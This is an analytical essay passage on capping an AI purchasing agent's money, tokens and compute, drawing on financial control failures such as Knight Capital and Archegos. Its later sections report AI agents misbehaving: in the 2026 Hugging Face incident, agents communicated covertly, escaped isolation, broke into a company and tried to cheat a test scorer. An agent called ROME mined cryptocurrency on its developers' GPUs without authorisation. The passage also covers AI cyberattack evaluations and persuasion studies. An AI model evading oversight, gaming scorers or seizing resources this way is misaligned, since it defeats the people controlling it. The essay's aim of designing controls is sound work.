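The laboratory could let the agent send suppliers only a fixed order form with fields for the item, quantity and delivery date. This leaves the agent very little room to persuade anyone or arrange credit. It also means that a member of staff has to write to the supplier when a delivery, such as a box of gloves, is late.

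## Learning from trading limits, credit limits and delegated spending authority

Regulators, banks and governments have long had to limit people whose intentions they can't check. A futures trader may be honest, reckless or trying to corner the market, and the exchange may not find out which in time to act. So these institutions cap things they can count, such as contracts held, the value of orders or the price of a purchase. Official reports describe in detail how some of those caps failed.

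### Four kinds of limit

#### Position limits

A position limit is a holding limit for financial markets. In the US, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) caps how many futures contracts a speculator may hold in certain commodities. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as natural gas, at a set price on a later date. According to the CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions Proposal*, the limits cover contracts in the month about to expire, in any other single month and in all months together. Genuine hedging is exempt, so a gas producer can sell next winter's output in advance without using up its limit.

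A trader could easily get round such a limit by spreading positions across several accounts, so the rules define which accounts to add together. The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) explains that traders must generally count all positions whose trading they control, all positions in accounts where they own at least 10%, and the positions of anyone they have agreed to act with, even if the agreement is unspoken.

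Under certain conditions, a firm can exclude positions from the total counted against its trading limit by giving up control of them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) describes an "independent account controller", who makes all the trading decisions for a client firm without its day-to-day direction. The firm may keep only as much control as it needs to supervise the controller and meet its duties to investors.

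#### Pre-trade checks

Brokers face a limit on orders as well as holdings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to firms that can send orders directly to an exchange. A broker must have controls designed to stop any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also stop orders with an implausible size or price and orders that look like duplicates.

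The broker chooses its own thresholds, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* reports that a broker may hand control of some regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker. The client must be better placed to carry them out and must not be trading for its own account.

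#### Credit limits

A bank's credit limit caps what the bank could lose if a client fails to pay. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes how the bank set and monitored these limits. A credit department, independent of the staff who dealt with clients, limited each client's "potential exposure", which was the most the bank expected to lose if the client defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of cases. The department also set limits on losses in imagined market crashes. A separate risk unit inside the business watched for breaches.

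#### Purchasing authority

US government employees can make small purchases with a payment card and little paperwork. The ceiling, called the micro-purchase threshold, has generally been $15,000 since 1 October 2025, up from $10,000. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) explains that the law requires such thresholds to be adjusted for inflation every five years. The council estimated from recent data that this increase would add about 49,000 awards a year to the roughly 562,000 already under the threshold.

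The threshold determines who has to approve a purchase and how much competition between suppliers the rules require, not how much the government buys in total, so busy employees have a reason to keep each purchase small. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.003 Policy* therefore forbids splitting a larger requirement into several purchases merely to stay under a threshold. The government is rewriting these rules, and the new text on simplified purchasing in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* keeps the ban for the higher threshold of $350,000 and refers readers elsewhere for small purchases.

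Deciding what counts as one requirement is difficult. *Split Purchases*, a guide for government cardholders, defines it as the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase. Suppose the laboratory requires a person's approval for orders above $900, and the agent knows that it needs three $400 pumps. Ordering them separately would be a split purchase. But if three technicians each request a pump on a different day and the agent orders each one as the request arrives, there are three separate $400 requirements and the agent has not split a purchase.

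The two cases produce the same three payments. They differ in what the agent knew and why it ordered as it did, which the payment gateway can't determine. The gateway could instead total all orders for similar goods over seven days and require approval if the sum exceeds $900. This would sometimes delay an innocent repeat order, but nobody would have to judge the agent's motives.

| Limit | Quantity | Meter | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
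|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position limit | Contracts held | Reports to the exchange and the CFTC | The CFTC or the exchange | An order to reduce the position, a fine or a trading ban |
| Pre-trade check | Value of orders, by customer and by firm | The broker's order system | The broker | Refusal of the order; a fine for a broker without proper controls |
| Bank credit limit | Possible loss if the client defaults | The bank's risk systems | The bank's credit department | A demand for more collateral or an end to the trades, if the bank insists |
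| Purchasing threshold | Price of one requirement | Card records and later audits | Congress and the FAR Council | Loss of the card or disciplinary action |

Only the pre-trade check resembles the laboratory's gateway, because it can block an action before it happens. The other limits mostly rely on someone noticing a breach and responding.

### Knight Capital and a limit connected to nothing

On 1 August 2012 a software error cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to the program that sent customers' orders to the market. The program divided each large "parent" order into small "child" orders. An old version of the program had a counter that stopped it once the parent order was complete.

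Knight stopped using that version in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether the old version still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the old version's on switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When 212 small orders reached that server, the old version started up and kept sending child orders because the counter was no longer there to stop it.

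In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't mean to buy and sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. These unwanted positions built up in an account with a limit of $2 million. They grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic check would have detected the breach almost immediately. But the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. The monitoring program showed positions only after trades had happened, sent no alerts, and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

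Knight's checks came before the order-splitting program, and the SEC faulted it for having no adequate check immediately before orders reached the market. The laboratory could easily make the same mistake. If the gateway approves a $900 order and another program then divides it among suppliers, a fault in the second program could send the order fifty times. The gateway therefore has to count orders as they leave the laboratory.

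Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders Knight had sent until the market filled them. The same gap lets five workers overspend a shared budget, and the remedy in both cases is to reserve the money when the order is sent.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the faulty function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the crisis, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old version on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

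Knight had also reviewed its controls the year before and concluded that they satisfied Rule 15c3-5. The review mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. After an unrelated error cost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether other systems could fail in similar ways. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, a small fraction of the trading loss, in the agency's first case under the rule.

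### Barings and the trader who kept the records

Barings, a British bank more than 200 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of trades by Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore. The inquiry by Britain's Board of Banking Supervision put the losses at £827 million. Leeson was in charge of both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades, which let him hide his losses in an account numbered 88888 while reporting profits to London. An internal audit had warned about this arrangement in 1994, but Barings left him in charge of both.

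A hard limit on Leeson's trading would have done little good if his own office had measured compliance. In the laboratory, the agent must not be able to edit the ledger, and it must not match invoices to orders or write the weekly report that the director reads. It could classify a purchase as a refund when matching invoices, or leave things out of the report even though the ledger is correct.

If the laboratory used a second copy of the same AI model to check the first, it would separate the jobs that Leeson combined, but the two copies could share blind spots and be misled by the same invoice. An ordinary counter and a bank statement are more independent checks, though less sophisticated.

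### Amaranth and the second exchange

In 2006 Amaranth Advisors, an $8 billion hedge fund, dominated trading in US natural gas contracts. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), it held as many as 100,000 contracts for a single month, equal to about 5% of the gas the country used in a year. The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) reviewed any trader with more than 12,000 contracts for a single month.

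In August 2006 NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its positions in two contracts that were close to expiring. Amaranth did so, but bought equivalent positions on ICE, another exchange, where no limits applied. Its total position stayed the same, and within a few days was growing again. By the end of the month Amaranth had bet on falling prices with nearly 100,000 September contracts, mostly on ICE. A one-cent change in the price would change the value of a position that large by $10 million.

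NYMEX had no routine access to traders' positions on ICE, so it couldn't calculate a trader's total position across the two exchanges. Traders knew this. When Amaranth's lead energy trader predicted questions from the CFTC about a sudden price change, another trader pointed out that most of the trades were swaps on ICE and wrote, "Until they monitor swaps no big deal."

The subcommittee found that traders used the two exchanges interchangeably and that prices on one affected prices on the other. A limit on only one exchange therefore mainly changed where Amaranth traded. From late August to mid-September, its gas positions lost more than $2 billion, and the fund had to liquidate.

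The laboratory would repeat NYMEX's mistake if it relied on separate caps with each model provider. With accounts at two providers and a cap of 50 million tokens at each, the agent could use 100 million. Neither provider would report a breach, because each counts only its own tokens. The laboratory needs one ledger that covers both, and the rules should count a new account's tokens toward the same total from the moment it opens.

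US regulators have since closed much of this gap. In 2020 the CFTC adopted limits that cover natural gas futures and economically equivalent swaps, wherever they are traded.

### Archegos and a limit that the bank could waive

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It relied heavily on swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client when a share rises and the client pays the bank when it falls. Archegos could gain or lose on billions of dollars' worth of shares without buying any, so a record of its share purchases would not have shown most of the danger.

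A bank protects itself by asking for a deposit, known as the margin. Until 2019 Archegos gave Credit Suisse an average of 20% of the value of its swaps. Credit Suisse then agreed to 7.5%, after Archegos argued that another bank asked for less. The deposit was fixed in dollars when each swap began. On a $100 million swap, the bank would hold $7.5 million. If the shares doubled to $200 million, that deposit would equal only 3.75% of their value. If the price then fell by more than that before the bank could sell, and Archegos couldn't pay, the bank would lose money.

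In March 2021 several of these shares fell sharply and Archegos defaulted. Hetzner (2021) put the combined losses of its lenders at $10 billion. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion of this.

Archegos had similar arrangements with several banks, and each bank could limit only its own exposure. If six banks each allow a client $1 billion of exposure, the client can have $6 billion in total without breaking any limit. A fall in prices then makes all six banks try to sell the same shares at once.

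This doesn't excuse Credit Suisse, whose own report concluded that its staff had all the information they needed. Its systems detected large and repeated breaches of its limits, but people tolerated them. The bank once waived a requirement for extra margin on condition that Archegos's portfolio leaned no more than 75% towards either rising or falling prices. When Archegos exceeded 75%, the bank gave it time to comply, in one case five months. In late 2019, after the value of Archegos had fallen by 40%, the credit department recommended more than doubling the limit on the bank's exposure to it. The bank had a contractual right to demand more margin when positions became too large, but never used it, apparently for fear of losing the client. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos in the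 days before the collapse.

The separation of duties had weakened too, although monitoring was still formally separate from sales. When the head of the risk unit that dealt with Archegos died in 2020, the bank replaced him with a manager who had handled Archegos in sales for several years.

#### Exposure in the laboratory

The purchasing agent doesn't trade swaps, but it can create a large exposure with a small payment. Suppose it rents a microscope for $300 a week under a contract that makes the laboratory liable for up to $40,000 of damage. The ledger records $300, and counting all future rent would add only a little more. If the robot arm knocks the microscope over, the laboratory could owe four times the agent's monthly budget.

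An exposure limit would cap the total that the laboratory could owe under all the agent's open contracts. With a limit of $15,000, the gateway would refuse this rental, or require the agent to buy insurance that reduces the liability. It would also have to refuse contracts that don't state a maximum liability. Such a limit is harder to automate than a spending cap because someone has to read the contracts. A list of standard contracts that the staff have already approved would remove most of that reading.

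Credit Suisse's experience also suggests that the laboratory should decide in advance what happens when an agent reaches its limit. Staff won't want to interrupt an agent that saves them a lot of work, just as a bank doesn't want to restrict a profitable client. If a person can grant exceptions, each exception should have an amount and an end date, and someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's work should approve it.

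### Whether position limits work

The Senate subcommittee found evidence in gas prices that a limit would have helped in 2006 if it had held, which stories of evasion don't show. Supply and demand for gas changed little that summer, yet the price gap between gas for March 2007 and gas for April 2007 fell from almost $2.50 per unit in July to less than 60 cents in September, as Amaranth collapsed. The subcommittee concluded that Amaranth's trades had inflated winter prices and that utilities and households had paid more as a result.

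Some observers drew the opposite conclusion, that the market had worked well because a reckless fund failed without bringing down other traders. People also continued to disagree about whether Amaranth had manipulated prices or merely held an enormous position. The price record is good evidence that one trader can move a market, but a single episode can't show how much calmer prices would be under an effective limit.

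Broader studies give less support to limits on speculators. Brunetti, Büyükşahin and Harris (2016) analysed the positions of different kinds of traders from 2005 to 2009. They found little evidence that speculators destabilised markets, and hedge funds tended to reduce volatility. If that is right, a limit tight enough to constrain many hedge funds could make prices less stable. But the finding is about speculators as a group, so it doesn't rule out harm from the occasional trader who holds 40% of a market. Limits have also been challenged in court. In 2012 a US court threw out an earlier set of CFTC limits because the agency had not first determined that they were necessary.

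Economists are asking whether position limits improve a whole market, in which thousands of traders react to each other. That dispute matters less to the laboratory, which mainly wants to know the most it can lose through its agent's payments. It can calculate that maximum if it has a complete meter and a hard cap. The research is more relevant to anyone who expects a cap on many AI agents to make an economy more stable, because restricting useful participants may do harm that the cap's designer didn't foresee.

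### Where AI agents differ from traders and employees

Many of these limits depend partly on fear of punishment. After the Archegos loss, Credit Suisse punished 23 people, dismissed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay. A government employee who splits purchases risks losing a card, and perhaps a job. These penalties have no obvious equivalent for an AI agent, which has no salary to recover. A developer could train an agent to avoid breaches, but that relies on the training having worked. Penalties can still encourage the company or laboratory that runs the agent to install a better gateway.

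Archegos also shows that people may ignore a limit for years even when doing so could end their careers. Punishment comes late and often falls on someone other than the person who gained from the breach. The laboratory is better placed than the bank here because it can use a gateway that refuses orders over the limit, which doesn't depend on deterrence.

Amaranth took days to rebuild its position on ICE, long enough for an exchange with the right data to notice. A software agent could move its orders to a new supplier or model provider in seconds, leaving the laboratory much less time to catch it. A monthly review of card statements may be adequate for an employee who buys a few things a week, but Knight's losses, which built up in 45 minutes, better show how quickly an automated buyer can go wrong. This is another reason to limit the agent's spending by the hour.

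The aggregation rules only partly address the problem of copied AI agents. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel reports that the CFTC extended its rules to "substantially identical" trading, so a person may have to add positions together because they follow the same strategy. But the rule applies to a person with an interest in several accounts, so it wouldn't combine the orders of a thousand unrelated laboratories whose agents all run on the same model.

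Those agents might still act as one. If a supplier's web page misleadingly claimed that a shortage was coming, all of them could order a year's supply of gloves on the same morning. Each would stay within its own $10,000 limit, but together they could spend $10 million. The tests for an independent account controller would not reveal the problem, because no agent directs another and none of them communicate. Separate offices and separate decisions are reasonable evidence that human managers are independent, but not that copies of one model are. A supplier or model provider may be the only party that can see the combined orders.

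In an oversight report published in December 2025, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, warned that AI agents might act beyond the authority their users intended. It suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can do and tracking their actions. Rule 15c3-5 already covers orders that an AI system produces, because brokers have to check orders whatever their source, but no comparable rule requires a glove supplier to check whether a purchasing agent is over its limit.

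## Testing whether a cap limits influence

Capping an agent's use of a resource guarantees a limit on the harm the agent does only if the harm per unit of that resource has a known maximum.

### Harm per dollar

Let r(a) be the cost of action a and H(a) the harm it does, both in dollars. Suppose that for every action open to the agent,

H(a) ≤ K · r(a)

where K is a known number. Suppose also that several actions together never do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. (Two chemicals that are dangerous only when mixed would break this rule, unless the specifier treats buying both as one action.) An agent with budget B can then do at most K · B of harm.

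For money lost through the gateway, K is 1, because an agent that pays $100 for nothing costs the laboratory $100. For the $40 bottle of solvent, K is at least 10,000 if the ruined samples were worth $400,000, and a $10,000 budget then guarantees that harm won't exceed $100 million. By this reasoning, limiting harm to $50,000 would require a budget of $5 a month.

If the world model has no maximum K on harm per dollar, even among the cheapest actions, no positive budget gives a guarantee. For any budget B and any unacceptable amount of harm D, the agent can afford some action that does more than 2D/B of harm per dollar. If it repeats that action until it can't afford another, it spends more than half the budget, so the total harm is more than B/2 × 2D/B = D. If the action works only once, the argument works only if a single affordable action does more than D of harm. Even a budget of zero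 allows a harmful action that costs nothing.

A resource cap doesn't necessarily limit harm, even if harm increases with resource use. In the square-root example from the proposal based on linear logic, an action that uses 0.01 units of the resource does 0.1 units of harm, which is 10 units of harm per unit of resource. Smaller actions do even more harm per unit.

A maximum always exists, since the smallest payment is a cent and no loss is infinite. But the maximum is useless if K · B exceeds what the laboratory owns. The laboratory can also lower K without changing the budget. If it keeps half the samples in another building, the same bottle of solvent does half the damage.

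### Persuasion

Messages are cheap, so K for persuasion depends mostly on how often they work and what the listener can do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The effects below are in points on this scale, compared with a chat about something non-political:

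| Human persuaders | Their effect | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

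The AI's replies averaged 294 words, so a six-turn conversation takes roughly 12,000 tokens, including the text resent at each turn. At the earlier example's average price of $5.40 per million tokens, each conversation costs about 6 cents. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. The laboratory agent's 50 million tokens would be enough for about 4,000 AI conversations a month.

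These results don't show that an AI could talk the laboratory's director into a bad contract. The participants were paid strangers with little at stake. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. But the effect on a director would need to last only until the contract was signed. If a 6-cent conversation had a 1% chance of producing a bad $2 million contract, the expected harm would be over $300,000 per dollar spent.

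Someone would have to read the messages to detect such a conversation. Neither the payment ledger nor the token meter would reveal it, since 12,000 tokens is less than an ordinary purchase may use.

### Breaking into computer networks

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests of AI models on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, averaged 16.

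Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that the best Opus 4.6 attempt completed 22 steps, cost about $80 and took around ten hours. Mythos cost five times as much per token, so a similar attempt would cost about $400. The laboratory agent's $10,000 would pay for 25 such attempts, and at the same success rate, seven or eight would succeed. If taking over such a network did $1 million of damage, the expected harm would be $750 per dollar spent.

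The simulated network was an easy target. The AI Security Institute told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no active defenders. The model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A well-defended company would presumably take more resources to break into, but the tests don't show how much more.

A token cap would be more effective here than against persuasion, because the models were still making progress as they approached 100 million tokens. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders will have to use more tokens finding flaws than attackers use exploiting them. If so, capping the attacker's tokens directly helps the defender. A 100-million-token attempt would also stand out on the laboratory's meter, which stops at 50 million. The agent would have to buy the rest elsewhere, and its dollar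 budget would easily cover that.

### Resources that nobody bought

Agents can also take resources they need. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with fewer safeguards than in its public products. Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to communicate and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

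Individual budgets didn't limit what the agents could do together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents pooled work and computing power from separate runs by sharing their discoveries. The budgets even helped the group choose which agents would take risks. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that looked for others with little budget left, which had less to lose, and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their runs.

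A payment ledger would have helped little, because the agents took access without paying for it. A token meter on each run would have shown a long run but not the cooperation between runs. The most direct meter would have counted messages between runs, with a limit of zero. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed some of these messages, as well as forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also alerted the company on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic knocked out an internal service. The break-in happened despite these signs, and a meter is useful only if someone is required to act on what it shows.

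Part of the cost is known. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 3 million GPU-hours to investigate, which outside experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. At 500 GPU-hours a month, the laboratory agent would take 500 years to use that much compute.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an earlier case involving ROME, an agent developed at the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, ROME used some of its developers' own graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to and its tasks didn't require it. The developers first learned of the problem from firewall alerts, which they initially took for an ordinary security issue. They traced the traffic to ROME by matching the times of the alerts with its activity logs.

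A cap on total GPU-hours would not have prevented the mining, because the developers had already set the processors aside for training and an hour of mining would count the same as an hour of training. An electricity meter might have shown the difference if the chips would otherwise have been idle, but the mining traffic had to pass through the firewall either way.

### How caps loosen

Even a compute cap that prevents a harm today may not prevent it in three years, because better methods let AI developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, then after three years a fixed cap will allow what a cap 27 times as large allows today. If it falls sixfold a year, the multiple is 216. The laboratory's 500 GPU-hours would then be equivalent to 13,500 or 108,000 of today's GPU-hours, and to more if the chips were also faster.

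To keep the cap equally strict after three years, the laboratory would have to lower it to about 19 hours at the slower rate, or about 2 hours at the faster one. The lower cap would barely restrict the laboratory's legitimate work if that work became more efficient at the same rate, but a chemistry simulation that still needed 300 GPU-hours would have to stop.

A spending cap loosens faster for some goods than for others. If the price of a given quality of AI work falls threefold a year, in three years $10,000 will buy what costs $270,000 today. If it falls tenfold a year, $10,000 will buy what costs $10 million today. The same budget won't buy many more gloves in three years than it does now. The price of AI work may also fall unevenly, since Mythos cost more per token than the model before it.

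Simulated cyberattacks show how quickly a fixed token cap can become less restrictive as models improve. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that newer models complete significantly more of the simulated attack with the same number of tokens. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, a month after the first version succeeded in 3. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but a yearly review of the cap would have come too late to respond to it.

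### What caps do prevent

Caps are much better at limiting how many times an agent can do something than at stopping it from doing it once. The laboratory agent has enough tokens for a conversation with the director, but talking to a million people individually would take 12 billion tokens, or 20 years of its monthly allowance. Buying those tokens elsewhere at the same price would cost about $65,000, or six and a half months of its dollar budget. The effect on opinions also fades, so the agent might have to repeat the conversations.

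The budget also limits copying. The experts' estimates for OpenAI's investigation work out to $1.33 to $5 per GPU-hour. At the lower price, the agent could rent about ten GPUs for a month with its whole budget, so it couldn't pay for thousands of copies of itself.

Rate limits can also reduce persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to the debaters' typing speed and made its messages about as short as theirs. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's persuasive effect fell from about 14 points to 10. That left it about as persuasive as the coached debaters, the best people in the study. The AI models followed the length instructions only loosely, and the researchers had to adjust the target every day to keep the average length right. A laboratory that wants such a limit should enforce it in software rather than rely on instructions to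 the model.

Caps also limit how long an agent can keep trying. OpenAI reports that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the Hugging Face incident. Nearly all the tasks these agents discussed came from a set that none of the company's models had solved. A lower token cap on each run might have ended many of those runs before the agents joined the attack. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after many runs ended. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended, and they think a lack of useful results also contributed to the drop in activity.

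Finally, some harms need a lot of material. A litre of burning ethanol releases the same energy however clever the agent is, so a limit on litres also limits the energy of a fire. It limits the damage in dollars less tightly, because a small fire next to the sample freezer could cost more than a large one in the car park.

### A test for a cap

The laboratory can check its caps against the harms it fears in four steps:

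1. List the harms, with a size for each, such as "a year of samples ruined".
2. Estimate the cheapest route to each harm. Include everything the agent already has, anything it could get free, and people it could hire or persuade.
3. Compare the route with the caps. A cap binds if the route needs more of that resource than the cap allows and the agent can't substitute something else. Leave a margin for cheaper methods before the next review.
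4. Where no cap binds, name another rule that blocks the route or reduces the damage.

The power-seeking theorems might help someone judge how likely the agent is to look for such a route, but not what the route would cost. Here is the test for the laboratory agent:

| Harm | Cheapest known route | Does a cap bind? | Further rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $10,000 paid out in a month | Orders through the gateway | Yes, the monthly budget | None |
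| A debt of $40,000 | Renting a microscope for $300 a week and damaging it | No | A limit on total liability |
| A year of samples ruined | A $40 bottle of the wrong solvent | No | A person checks each chemical before use; samples in two buildings |
| A bad $2 million contract | A conversation costing about 6 cents | No | A second signature from someone the agent can't contact |
| A break-in at a weakly defended company | $80 to $400 of computing | No, because the agent can buy tokens elsewhere | No network access except through the gateway; approved computing suppliers only |
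| A large successor model | 28 million GPU-hours | Yes, by a wide margin | A review whenever methods or prices change |
| A large solvent fire | Many litres of solvent | Yes, if the limit covers the whole room | A stock count by someone other than the agent |

The successor model example shows why the third step has to account for substitution. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take about 28 million hours on an H100 running at its full speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Under the cap of 500 GPU-hours a month alone, that would take 56,000 months. But the agent could also spend its monthly $10,000 on renting up to 7,500 more GPU-hours, which would cut the time to about 3,500 months. If the computation needed fell sixfold a year, one month's limits would be enough to train an equally capable model after about four and a half years. If it fell threefold a year, this would take about seven and a half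 years.

The "no" entries in the table are more reliable than the "yes" entries, because finding one way to cause a harm within a cap proves that the cap doesn't prevent it, while a "yes" may only mean that nobody has found a way yet. Before July 2026, few people would have listed hundreds of separately budgeted agents cooperating to cheat on a test. The laboratory could look for missed routes by asking a few staff to play the agent for a week, with pretend money and worthless samples, and seeing how little they need to spend to ruin the samples.
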